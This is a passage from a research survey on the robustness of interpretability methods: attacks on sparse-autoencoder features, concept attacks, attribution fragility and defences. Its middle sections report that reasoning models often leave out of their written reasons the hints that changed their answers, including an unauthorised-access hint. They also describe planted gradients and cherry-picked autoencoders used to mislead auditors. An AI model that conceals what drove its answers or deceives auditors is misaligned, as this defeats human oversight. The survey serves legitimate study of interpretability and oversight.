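Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat robustness as a search over inputs. They compare two texts by the sets $I_k$ of their $k$ most active features:

$$d_z(z,z')=1-\frac{|I_k(z)\cap I_k(z')|}{k}$$

An untargeted attack is a search for a small edit that changes a text's features as much as possible. A targeted attack is meant to make the text's features resemble those of a second, unrelated text. Each attack also has a version meant to switch a single chosen feature on or off.

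The search adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find prompts that make language models produce harmful output:

1. Choose a smooth loss on the autoencoder's scores, because the overlap between two sets has no useful gradient, and differentiate it with respect to the token vectors.
2. Use the gradient to list 300 promising replacement tokens.
3. Sample 100 or 200 edited texts from these and test each one with the real distance.
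4. Keep the best text and repeat, for 10 to 30 rounds.

Unlike the synonym attacks on text classifiers, this search can insert any token, including fragments of code. It also has no term that keeps the model's output the same, so Li and colleagues checked the output afterwards.

Each attack may change only one token, either by replacing a token or by adding one at the end. The results are averaged over separate attacks on every position, so an attacker who picked the best position would do better than the average. The models were the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. The four datasets paired harmful instructions with harmless ones, business news with sports news, positive film reviews with negative ones, and sentences about art with sentences about science.

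An earlier version of the paper, which allowed suffixes of up to three tokens, gives exact figures for the art and science sentences. The first two rows of the table show the relative change in overlap, and the others show how often the attack succeeded.

| Goal | Llama 3 8B, suffix | Llama 3 8B, replacement | Gemma 2 9B, suffix | Gemma 2 9B, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move away from the original features | −89.1% | −84.6% | −85.5% | −79.8% |
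| Move towards the second text's features | +74.5% | +29.2% | +68.8% | +31.9% |
| Switch on a feature of the second text | 55.9% | 59.2% | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Switch off a feature the second text lacks | 91.4% | 86.4% | 82.3% | 84.8% |
| Switch off one of the strongest features | 22.9% | 34.3% | 30.5% | 32.6% |
| Switch on one of the weakest features | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Li and colleagues suspect that the last row contains many dead features, which no input can activate.

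The relative changes make the targeted attack look stronger than it is. For Gemma, an increase of 68.8 per cent means the overlap rose from 30.1 to 50.8 per cent, so the attacked text still lacked about half of the second text's features. The untargeted attack was more thorough, leaving an overlap with the original of 14.5 per cent on Gemma and 10.9 per cent on Llama. Unrelated sentences in this dataset share about 31 per cent, so the attacked sentence has less in common with its original than an unrelated sentence does. This suggests that the odd token pushes the activation away from those that ordinary text produces.

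The untargeted attack worked better in later layers, but the targeted attack worked less well. On Gemma, the untargeted attack reduced the overlap by 78.3 per cent in layer 10 and by 93.7 per cent in layer 40. The targeted attack reached an overlap of 64.8 per cent in layer 10 and 39.1 per cent in layer 40. BERT's attention heads were also more fragile in later layers.

One of the attacks on single features targets a feature from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE features. The feature responds to words such as "hurled", "fled" and "fell". In a sentence about a man who was stabbed several times and then hurled a radio at a post, replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" switches the feature off at "hurled", even though the sentence still describes the same throw.

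Suffixes computed on one model also worked on another, but less well. Those made for Llama cut the overlap on Gemma by 45.3 per cent, about half their effect on Llama. Part of this effect may come simply from adding a strange token.

### The autoencoder or the language model

A new feature list can mean that the autoencoder misrepresents an activation that has hardly changed, or that it accurately represents an activation that has changed. To distinguish these cases, Li and colleagues ended every prompt with "The previous sentence is about" and let the language model continue. GPT-4.1-mini then judged whether the continuations before and after an attack had the same main topic. The topic stayed the same in 93 to 100 per cent of successful attacks, depending on the model, dataset and type of edit. GPT-4.1-mini's judgements matched human labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

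There were exceptions. After one attack on a sentence about a statue of a civil rights activist, Gemma wrote that the sentence was about the differential geometry of curves and surfaces, so the new features may well have been accurate in that case.

Checking for the same topic is also a weak test, because a model can summarise a sentence correctly while its activations differ in many other ways. The current version of the paper adds a test with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a property from the activations. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks do not notably affect the language model's own activations. This is better evidence against the autoencoder, though a probe detects only the property it was trained on.

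Their definition of robustness also relies on the assumption that the meaning of a text changes roughly in proportion to the number of edited tokens. But a single added "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, and a paraphrase can replace nearly every word without changing the meaning. The assumption is most plausible for edits like "Mesozoic", which add nonsense but leave the sentence's main point clear.

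Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, start from almost the opposite idea. Their autoencoder, applied to a convolutional ResNet-18 and to ViT-B/32, reserves some features for user-defined concepts such as "beard". They use the concept scores to detect adversarial images and treat distorted scores as a sign of where the model is vulnerable. This makes sense only if the features change because the model's internal state has changed. An attack that causes a wrong prediction must change that state somewhere. The attacks of Li and colleagues mostly leave the output's topic unchanged, so it is less clear how the features should respond to them.

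### Features near the cutoff

Part of the fragility comes from the activation function $\phi$. Suppose a TopK autoencoder keeps the two highest-scoring features, and three features have scores of 3, 1.02 and 1.00. If the third score rises by only 0.03, the second feature's activation drops from 1.02 to zero and the third's jumps from zero to 1.03. With ReLU, all three features would have stayed active.

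The output of a TopK or JumpReLU encoder can jump, so no bound on curvature limits how much it changes. Gradient maps are fragile because they change quickly where the curvature is high, but they still change continuously if the network is smooth.

Ordinary rewording can cause such jumps. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK autoencoders on the activations of the older language model GPT-2 and checked which features stayed active after a paraphrase. In their widest autoencoder, which kept 128 features, 94.1 per cent of the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6 per cent of those furthest from it. One rare feature ranked 128th, 0.022 above the cutoff. After a paraphrase that preserved the sentence's content, it fell to 155th and was no longer active.

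Rare features were affected most. When Huang and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the share of rare features that survived a paraphrase fell from 64.5 to 49.7 per cent on average. The autoencoder's reconstructions improved at the same time, so anyone choosing by reconstruction error would have picked the less reliable version. Widening the autoencoder without changing $k$ made little difference. Tian and colleagues did find, across seven variants of the design, that wider autoencoders have less sensitive features on average, but they used newly written texts instead of paraphrases.

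Common features are much more robust, and at least 95 per cent of them survived in the main comparison. Li and colleagues' untargeted attack removed 80 to 89 per cent of the most active features, so features near the cutoff probably account for only part of its effect.

### Sturdier autoencoders

Huang and colleagues tried to solve this problem by widening the gap between the features that TopK keeps and those it discards. The share of texts with a crowded cutoff fell from 54.0 to 26.8 per cent, but the reconstruction error quadrupled and fewer rare features survived than before. They had more success with a loss that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors when the text is paraphrased. On new texts, this loss raised the survival of rare features from 46.7 to 55.5 per cent for GPT-2 but made almost no difference for Gemma 2 9B (64.7 per cent before and 63.9 per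 cent after).

A theoretical guarantee comes from *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). It changes the training objective so that the best feature vector for an activation can change by at most $L$ times as much as the activation, where

$$L\le\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\lambda_2}}$$

and $\lambda_2$ is a weight in the objective. Quadrupling $\lambda_2$ halves the bound. The guarantee covers only the step from activations to features. An attacker edits the text, and a single new token can move the activation a long way before the autoencoder sees it. A feature's strength can also change smoothly and still cross zero, which would change the set of active features.

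Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, replace 30 per cent of the tokens with "..." while training the autoencoder. This discourages absorption, in which a specific feature takes over part of a general one, so that a feature for words beginning with S may respond only to short ones. Classifiers trained on the resulting features did slightly better on unfamiliar data, by about 1.5 percentage points for Pythia and 2.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Neither this method nor Huang and colleagues' loss was tested in their experiments against an attacker's search, which is a harder test than unfamiliar data or paraphrases.

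Even without an attack on the input, two autoencoders that differ only in their random starting weights can learn different features from the same language model. Two such runs on Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features, according to a 2025 result cited in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello explain this instability theoretically in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) and propose a variant of TopK that reduces it. A dishonest developer could exploit the instability by training several autoencoders and showing an auditor the one with the most harmless-looking features. Unlike the manipulations of BERT, this would leave the language model unchanged.

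Li and colleagues expect two related tools, transcoders and crosscoders, to be just as fragile, but they report no experiments on them. Transcoders learn features that reproduce what a layer computes, and crosscoders learn features shared by several layers.

### An earlier attack on concepts

Researchers had attacked concept-based explanations before sparse autoencoders became common. Brown and Kvinge (2021), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, targeted TCAV, a method that measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a class such as "zebra". The user supplies example images of the concept and some other images. A linear classifier separates the two groups by their activations in a chosen layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary becomes the concept vector $v_C$. If $s(a)$ is the class score as a function of the activation $a$, the concept's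 influence on one image is

$$S=\nabla s(a)\cdot v_C$$

A positive value means that making the activation more "striped" would raise the score for "zebra". TCAV averages this over many images of the class.

The attacker alters the example images but not the zebra pictures or the network. Each pixel may change by at most 8/255 of the full range. The changes move the examples' activations towards the average activation of unrelated images, so the concept vector no longer points towards stripes. In the targeted version, the activations move towards those of another concept. For example, an attacker can alter pictures of corgis until "corgi" appears to be an important concept for recognising honeycombs.

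On the convolutional network InceptionV1, the influence of stripes on "zebra" fell from 0.69 to 0.29 in one layer and from 0.90 to 0.39 in another. Random noise lowered the same scores to 0.61 and 0.62, so noise alone caused more than half of the drop in the second layer.

Brown and Kvinge tested a vision transformer on the images they had altered for InceptionV1. The influence of stripes fell significantly in all but block 4 of the five transformer blocks they examined. This is evidence for the carry-over view, since an attack computed on a convolutional network worked on a transformer without adjustment. It doesn't show which architecture is more fragile, because they did not compute an attack on the transformer directly.

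Li and colleagues must find a new edit for each text, whereas in the other concept attack, a single set of altered example images corrupts every later explanation that uses the concept. Feature labels similarly depend on example texts, so someone who controlled those texts might be able to make a label misleading, though Li and colleagues attack only the text being explained.

### Hints that the written reasons leave out

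A language model can also explain itself in words. Reasoning that it writes out before answering is called a chain of thought. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025) note in their review, *Explainability of Large Language Models*, that it remains unclear whether such reasons are faithful.

The usual test adds a hint to the prompt:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
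2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the questions where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the written reasons mention the hint.

If a model changes its answer on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the rate is 25 per cent. The other 800 questions don't count because there is no sign that the hint affected the answers. Some of the changes may be random, since a model can give different answers to the same prompt, and in those cases the model is right not to mention the hint.

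Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) established this kind of experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was "(A)". In another, the user suggested an answer and asked what the model thought. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. They read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

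The explanations changed to fit the new answers. In one example, the question was whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting "from outside the eighteen" was plausible. The model first answered yes, and its explanation was that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football. With the biased prompt, it answered no, and its explanation was that "the eighteen" probably referred to American football or golf. Someone who saw only the second explanation would look for a gap in the model's knowledge of sport and have no reason to suspect the prompt.

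### Reasoning models

Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. In *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues such as a professor's opinion to general-knowledge questions. When the cue changed the answer, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 described its influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without this training. A later study, *Lie to Me* (2026), points out that this comparison covered only sycophancy hints, which test whether a model defers to someone's stated opinion.

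In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models six kinds of hint. These included opinions, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the solution. On average, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hints it had used 39 per cent of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25 per cent. When they had used the unauthorised-access hint, however, Claude mentioned it more often than R1 did (41 per cent against 19 per cent).

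The results vary even more with logical puzzles. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time but helpful ones less than 2 per cent, across 445 puzzles. This may be because a model has to discuss a bad hint to argue against it, but can follow a good one without comment. Acknowledging a hint is a looser criterion than admitting that it changed the answer, so the 94.6 per cent is not directly comparable with the 39 or 59 per cent.

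The same model's rate ranges from below 2 to nearly 95 per cent depending on the hint, the task and the way of counting, so no single figure describes how faithful its reasons are. The models in these experiments date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may behave differently.

### How written reasons differ from attributions

An attribution is computed from the model and input by a formula $g(f,x)$, so an auditor with the same model can recompute it and an attacker can differentiate it. A written reason has no such formula. The model samples it word by word, so two runs on the same prompt can give different reasons, and any further training can change how the model explains itself. Integrated gradients must also add up to the change in output, but no similar requirement lets a reader check that a list of written reasons is complete.

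The hint experiments also differ from a typical input attack in that the prediction changes and the explanation does not show the cause. AdViT is the closest of the image attacks, but it needs a special loss term to keep the heatmap normal. The person who writes a hint does nothing to keep it out of the explanation, and needs only a sentence in plain language, with no gradients or access to the weights.

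A chain of thought can also influence the answer it explains, because the model receives its own reasoning as input before it answers. Researchers can therefore edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Attribution heatmaps don't allow this test, because computing one has no effect on the prediction. *Lie to Me* describes experiments in which researchers cut short the reasoning of Claude models, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning has been cut or corrupted, the model probably did not depend on it. The test can still miss a hint that the reasoning omits, because the model may depend on that hint as well as on every step it wrote.

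The transformer architecture matters little for either kind of explanation. Sparse autoencoders also work on convolutional networks, such as the ResNet-18 that Ding and colleagues used, and the jumps at the cutoff come from the autoencoder itself. Hint experiments require a model that can follow a prompt and write an explanation. In practice such models are transformers, but none of these experiments shows that attention causes the explanations to leave out the hints.

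## Whether a changed explanation is a wrong one

Most experiments on input attacks count an attack as successful if two inputs look alike and get the same prediction but very different explanations. The second explanation is false only if the model reached its answer the same way both times. If the model relied on different parts of the two inputs, a faithful explanation should change.

### The similarity assumption

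Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call the idea behind these experiments the prediction assumption. It holds that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar, so a method that explains such inputs differently is unfaithful. A related assumption holds that two models make the same predictions only if they reason alike. Jacovi and Goldberg present both as assumptions that researchers already use, without defending them. They add that the prediction assumption is more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because one counterexample is enough to disprove it, while a proof would require checking a vast number of inputs.

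Ivankay and colleagues cite the prediction assumption in support of TextExplanationFooler. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) adopts a version of the assumption as an axiom for its method of stabilising explanations.

Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude this from their own attack. In their discussion they write that a gradient map measures the network's sensitivity at one image, and does so correctly both before and after the attack. The two maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

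A function of two features illustrates the point:

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\max(x_1,x_2)$$

The inputs (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00) are almost the same, and the output is 1.00 for both. At the first input, a slight change to $x_1$ changes the output, but a slight change to $x_2$ does not. The reverse is true at the second input, so the gradient map flips completely. The table also shows two other attributions, which both use 0 as the baseline for a missing feature.

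| Attribution | At (1.00, 0.99) | At (0.99, 1.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.00, 0) | (0, 1.00) |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) |

All six results are correct. The Shapley values barely change because they also include what each feature would contribute without the other, and those contributions are nearly equal. Someone who takes the gradient map to mean that $x_2$ is irrelevant is misinterpreting a correct result.

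The distinction affects what a defender should repair. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) notes of earlier work on fragile explanations that making the explanation procedure steadier does not correct the model's shifting reliance on evidence.

### How often the model itself changes

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that an unchanged label is weak evidence that a model's reasoning is unchanged. A two-class classifier that guessed at random would keep its label half the time. To test whether reasoning changes, they built a two-stage classifier whose evidence they could observe without an attribution method. One network selects about a fifth of the words in a sentence, and another classifies the sentence from those words alone.

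They then searched for synonym replacements in sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, that kept the prediction but changed the selection. With a tenth of the words replaced, 31.8 per cent of the sentences had an altered version whose selection shared no words with the original selection, even when synonyms counted as the same word. With a fifth replaced, 50.5 per cent did. The model certainly used different evidence for these altered versions, so a faithful explanation would have to show the change.

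The figures may overstate the problem for ordinary classifiers, because a model that must either select or discard each word can switch abruptly, whereas BERT processes every word and can gradually change how much it relies on each one. But the experiment refutes the general claim that similar texts with the same label must have the same explanation.

Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, try to fix the test with a stricter definition of similar inputs, which also requires the score of the predicted class to stay close. The max function shows that this isn't enough, since its output is exactly the same at both points.

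Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, look inside the model instead. In a small network they found altered inputs that kept their class although their internal vectors resembled those of the other class. One of their measures therefore divides the relative change in the explanation $e$ by the relative change in an internal representation $\mathcal L$:

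$$\max_{x'}\frac{\left\|\dfrac{e_x-e_{x'}}{e_x}\right\|}{\max\left(\left\|\dfrac{\mathcal L_x-\mathcal L_{x'}}{\mathcal L_x}\right\|,\ \epsilon_{\min}\right)}$$

The small constant $\epsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. If the explanation and the representation both change by 50 per cent, the ratio is 1. If the explanation changes by 50 per cent but the representation by only 1 per cent, the ratio is 50, which is much more suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues tested this measure on tabular data with logistic regression and small neural networks. A transformer has a vector for every token in every layer, so the result would depend on which vectors the experimenter compares. A large internal change may also not affect the answer.

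### Which attacks produce false explanations

When an attack also changes the prediction, as A-SAGE does, the new heatmap may accurately show why the model now gives the wrong answer. An unchanged heatmap alongside a wrong prediction is more suspect.

For attacks on text, whether a changed explanation is wrong depends largely on whether the replacement words keep the meaning. In the example from TextExplanationFooler, "clinton" replaced "rumsfeld". The topic is still world news, but the sentence is about a different person, so the explanation should change if the model has learned different associations for the two names.

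Replacements that are not true synonyms are probably common. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined the word vectors that TextExplanationFooler draws its candidates from. For words that another attack had replaced in news items, they took the 30 nearest candidates and looked them up in WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. On average, 0.22 of the 30 were synonyms in the sense the text used, 1.01 were synonyms in some other sense, and 1.55 were forms of the same word. The other 27.22 were none of these. WordNet's lists are narrow, so some of the rest may be acceptable, and TextExplanationFooler also filters by part of speech and considers only 15 candidates. Even so, most of its options are unlikely to be true synonyms.

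The later attack by Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues takes its candidate words from a language model, which may make this worse. When Chiang and Lee masked each word and took BERT's 30 best guesses, on average only 0.08 of the 30 were synonyms in the right sense, and 0.06 were antonyms. The guesses fit the sentence grammatically but can change its meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit the same gap.

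A model with planted gradients is a clearer case of deception. Wang and colleagues added a network to BERT that hardly affected its predictions but made the gradient map highlight the first word of the text. The map still shows the combined model's derivatives correctly, but it gives a false account of which words decide the answer, which is what an auditor wants to know. Ju and colleagues object that such attacks work only on people who don't look at the model's structure. That is a fair reply for a researcher studying their own model, but it doesn't help a regulator who can only query a vendor's model and request explanations.

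X-Shift also leaves little room for an innocent reading, because CLIP's label does not depend on the patch vectors behind the heatmap.

### Deleting the highlighted parts

The most direct check resembles one that Heo and colleagues ran on their manipulated network. The experimenter deletes features of the attacked input in the order the new explanation ranks them, then restores the input and repeats the test with the old explanation's ranking. If the new order lowers the output faster, the explanation probably reflects a real change in the model. If the old order does, the new explanation is probably false.

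The usual score is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), the average fall in output as an input's $N$ features disappear one by one:

$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f(x)-f(x_{\text{without the top } i})\bigr)$$

Suppose a test deletes the features of the max function at (0.99, 1.00) by setting them to 0 one at a time. Deleting them in the order given by the new gradient map lowers the output by 0.01 and then by 1.00 in total, so the score, which is the average fall, is 0.505. The old order gives 0.500. The new map, which is the right one, scores higher, but the margin would disappear in the noise of a real experiment. It is this small because the gradient describes the effect of small changes to the input, and deletion is a large one.

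Removing part of an image also creates an unfamiliar input. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out patches of ImageNet photographs and found that a ResNet-50 began to predict labels such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze". They then tested four sets of explanations on the ResNet: LIME explanations generated for the ResNet itself, for an identical network trained from a different random start, and for a transformer, as well as random explanations. Deleting the highlighted patches changed the ResNet's predictions about equally fast for all four, so the test did not distinguish real explanations from random ones.

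A vision transformer can avoid much of this problem because it can run on any subset of its patches. When Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens of the deleted patches from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, its own explanations clearly scored better than the random ones. The test is therefore useful for transformers, but it can mislead when comparing them with convolutional networks. If it fails on the convolutional network, the transformer's explanations may look more faithful for that reason alone. Training the ResNet on images with half the patches missing greatly reduced its bias.

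Text transformers are harder to test. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it with a mask token helps only if the model has learned to handle masks. BERT was pretrained on masked text, but GPT-2 has no mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions and the model was trained on inputs altered in the same way.

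The choice of intervention can decide which attribution method scores best. Ju and colleagues compared three methods on BERT. One scores a word by deleting it, another by replacing it with BERT's own guesses, and the third by using padding tokens. Each method scored best when the test used the same intervention, so the tests partly measured how closely each method resembled the test.

Scores from different models are not directly comparable either. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with small functions of four features, all equal to 1. If the output is

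$$0.7\,(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3\,(x_3\lor x_4)$$

then either feature of a pair is enough, and no order of deletion can score above 0.6. Replace "or" with "and", so that both features of a pair are necessary, and the best possible score is 0.925. Among real transformers the best possible score on short reviews averaged about 0.3 for one RoBERTa model and 0.8 for one BERT model, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second.

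Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each score by the lowest and highest that any order could achieve on that model and input:

$$\mathrm{NAOPC}=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{highest}}-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{lowest}}}$$

This rescaling often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it rarely changed the ranking of methods on a single model. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, and an approximate search took about ten minutes for a text of 512 tokens. The rescaling can also exaggerate small differences, as in the max example, where it turns 0.505 and 0.500 into 1 and 0.

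### Noise, accuracy and human judgement

Random changes of the same size as the attack serve as a baseline, but they can also test an explanation directly. Infidelity, a measure that Sarpong and Commey describe, compares the change in output that an attribution $\phi$ predicts with the actual change:

$$\mathbb E_I\left[\bigl(I^{T}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\right]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation. For the max function at (1.00, 0.99), the gradient map (1, 0) predicts the change in output exactly if $x_1$ falls by 0.005. If $x_1$ falls by 0.1, the map predicts that the output will fall by 0.1, but it falls by only 0.01. The map's accuracy therefore depends on the size of the perturbation, so the test should use the size that matters to the reader.

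A random change of the same size as an attack can still differ from it in other ways. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, uniform noise of at most 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the images, and noise of 0.06 changed it for 85 per cent. Noise at that level tests the model as much as the explanation. In text, random synonyms have the same faults as the candidate list they are drawn from. A transformer's tokenizer may also split a rare replacement into several tokens where an LSTM would use a single vector, so the same edit can disturb one model more than the other.

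Comparing models of equal accuracy removes one source of bias, because a poorly trained model may react erratically to small changes. But equally accurate models can rely on different evidence, and their accuracy does not show which evidence they use. Ju and colleagues trained BERT on a multiple-choice reading test, and it answered 65.7 per cent of the questions correctly. When they deleted the questions and left only the passages and answer options, it kept its original answer 64.0 per cent of the time, which suggests that it was often ignoring the question.

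People can judge whether an edit preserves the meaning of a text, which automatic filters do badly. Chiang and Lee found that similarity scores from sentence encoders let through replacements that change the meaning, and that a standard grammar checker missed most wrong verb forms. The judges should see only the two texts. If they also see the heatmaps, they may start to judge which heatmap looks sensible, which Jacovi and Goldberg point out measures plausibility instead of faithfulness. Even when people judge a paraphrase to be perfect, a transformer may rely on different words in it.

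### A matched comparison

No experiment described so far combines these checks across architectures. Ivankay and colleagues compared networks of unequal accuracy, and Repetto and colleagues used different explanation methods for the two groups. *Does Explainability Transfer?* used the same data, class to explain, preprocessing and settings for each measure across eight image networks, but it did not test attacks. It also found that attention rollout was very stable but located objects poorly, which is a reason not to judge explanations by stability alone.

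A fairer comparison could proceed as follows:

1. Train convolutional networks and transformers of similar size on the same data, each from several random starts, and compare them at equal accuracy. Train all of them on inputs with parts missing, so that deletion is familiar to every model.
2. Select inputs that every model classifies correctly and with high confidence. Ju and colleagues recommend excluding uncertain predictions because the reasoning behind them is more likely to be unstable.
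3. Use the same explanation methods on both architectures, with the same baselines. Report attention maps and other methods that need a transformer separately.
4. Attack each model directly with the same limit on changes, and continue until more steps bring no improvement. Keep all the class probabilities close to the original ones, and run random changes of the same size. For text, use only replacements that human judges have approved.
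5. On each attacked input, delete features in the order of the old explanation and of the new one, and rescale the scores. Repeat this with smaller changes, since complete deletion can miss what a gradient map describes.

The main result would then be the share of attacked inputs on which the old explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than the new one does. If a transformer's explanations change often but remain accurate, its reasoning is unstable, which calls for a different fix than false explanations do.

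The deletion test needs checking on models where we already know whether the explanation is wrong. One control could be a network with planted gradients, built in both architectures, whose new explanation is false by design. The other could be a two-stage classifier like that of Ju and colleagues, where the experimenter can see which words the model used. If the test gives wrong results on these models, its results on ordinary models are weak evidence.

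## Which defences carry over to transformers

The common training methods for stabilising gradient maps also help vision transformers, but most of them either fail to stabilise attention maps or make them less stable. One defence built for vision transformers has a mathematical guarantee, but only against changes hundreds of times smaller than those attackers make.

An attack computed on an undefended network may fail on a defended one only because the attacker didn't design it for that network. In a convincing test, the attacker computes a new attack with the defence in place. Only some defences have been tested this way.

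### Training remedies for gradient maps

Mehrpanah and colleagues tried five ways of training a network so that its gradient maps change less:

- A curvature penalty adds $\lambda\,\|\nabla_x \log p_y(x)\|^2$ to the training loss, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. This penalises slopes, but near the end of training the second derivatives of the log-probability are roughly products of slopes, so reducing one reduces the other.
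- Adversarial training looks for the small change to each training image that most increases the classification error, and trains on the altered image as well.
- Flat-minimum training does the same with the weights. Before each update it moves them to the worst point nearby, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights.
- Smoother activation functions replace ReLU before training starts. The ResNet gets softplus with $\beta=1$ and the transformer gets GELU.
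- A larger learning rate steers training towards flatter solutions at no extra cost.

They also replaced ReLU after training, as Dombrowski and colleagues had done on VGG-16. The table gives accuracy and the sensitivity of gradient maps on Imagenette, where 0 means an attack cannot turn the map. They stopped each run at about the same training loss to make the networks comparable.

| Remedy | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, sensitivity | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, sensitivity |
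|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Flat-minimum training | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
| Smoother units from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother units after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Larger learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

The larger learning rate offers the best balance of protection, accuracy and training speed. On the ResNet, it reduces the angle by which an attack can turn the explanation map from about 35 degrees to 6; on the transformer, the angle falls from 6 degrees to 4. Accuracy rises by six points on both. The curvature penalty protects about as well but makes training roughly four times slower, because each step has to compute second derivatives. Adversarial and flat-minimum training are also slow, since they need a second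 backward pass.

Smoothing the ResNet after training reduces its accuracy to 10 per cent, which is chance level with ten classes, so its sensitivity of 0.00 is worthless. Keeping the original network for predictions and using the smoothed copy only for heatmaps helps little, because a copy with chance accuracy is a poor guide to the original's decisions. The transformer loses less accuracy, probably because GELU is much closer to ReLU than this softplus is.

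The transformer's gains look even smaller when compared with a standard ViT. A standard ViT already uses GELU, so it starts from the row for smoother units, where sensitivity is 0.07. The larger learning rate reaches the same value with ReLU. Mehrpanah and colleagues did not combine GELU with the other remedies on a transformer with ordinary attention, so it is unclear whether any of them would make a standard ViT's gradient maps steadier; the higher accuracy is a separate benefit.

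Vision transformers also need a modified version of the learning-rate remedy. The curvature of the loss in the final classification layer grows with the squared length of the layer's input vector, and these transformers produce long vectors, so a single high rate made training diverge. Mehrpanah and colleagues raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.1 for the body of the network but only to 0.01 for the last layer. Even on the ResNet, the highest rates made the maps less stable again. The remedy acts during training from scratch, so it offers little to someone who downloads a pretrained model unless it also works during fine-tuning, which Mehrpanah and colleagues did not test.

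### Smaller datasets and the strength of the attack

On smaller datasets the remedies are less dependable. The next table gives the sensitivity of gradient maps on STL10 and CIFAR-10.

| Remedy | STL10, ResNet-34 | STL10, ViT-Tiny | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Curvature penalty | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.22 |
| Adversarial training | 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
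| Flat-minimum training | 0.16 | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Smoother units from the start | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| Larger learning rate | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Smoother activation functions greatly reduced the sensitivity of both ResNets but had almost no effect on the two small transformers. This is consistent with much of a transformer's curvature coming from attention, which smoother activation functions don't change. The curvature penalty made the ResNet-18 worse, so it is not a safe choice even on convolutional networks.

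Adversarial training and the larger learning rate lowered the figure on all six networks across the three datasets. On STL10, however, the larger learning rate made the transformer's integrated gradients (from 0.39 to 0.47) and Grad-CAM maps (from 0.38 to 0.53) less stable, while adversarial training improved both. The adversarial training was mild. On Imagenette, the limit on the training perturbations was 0.0001 for the ResNet and 0.001 for the transformer, in units where the pixel values have a standard deviation of 1. Stronger training might help more, with some loss of accuracy.

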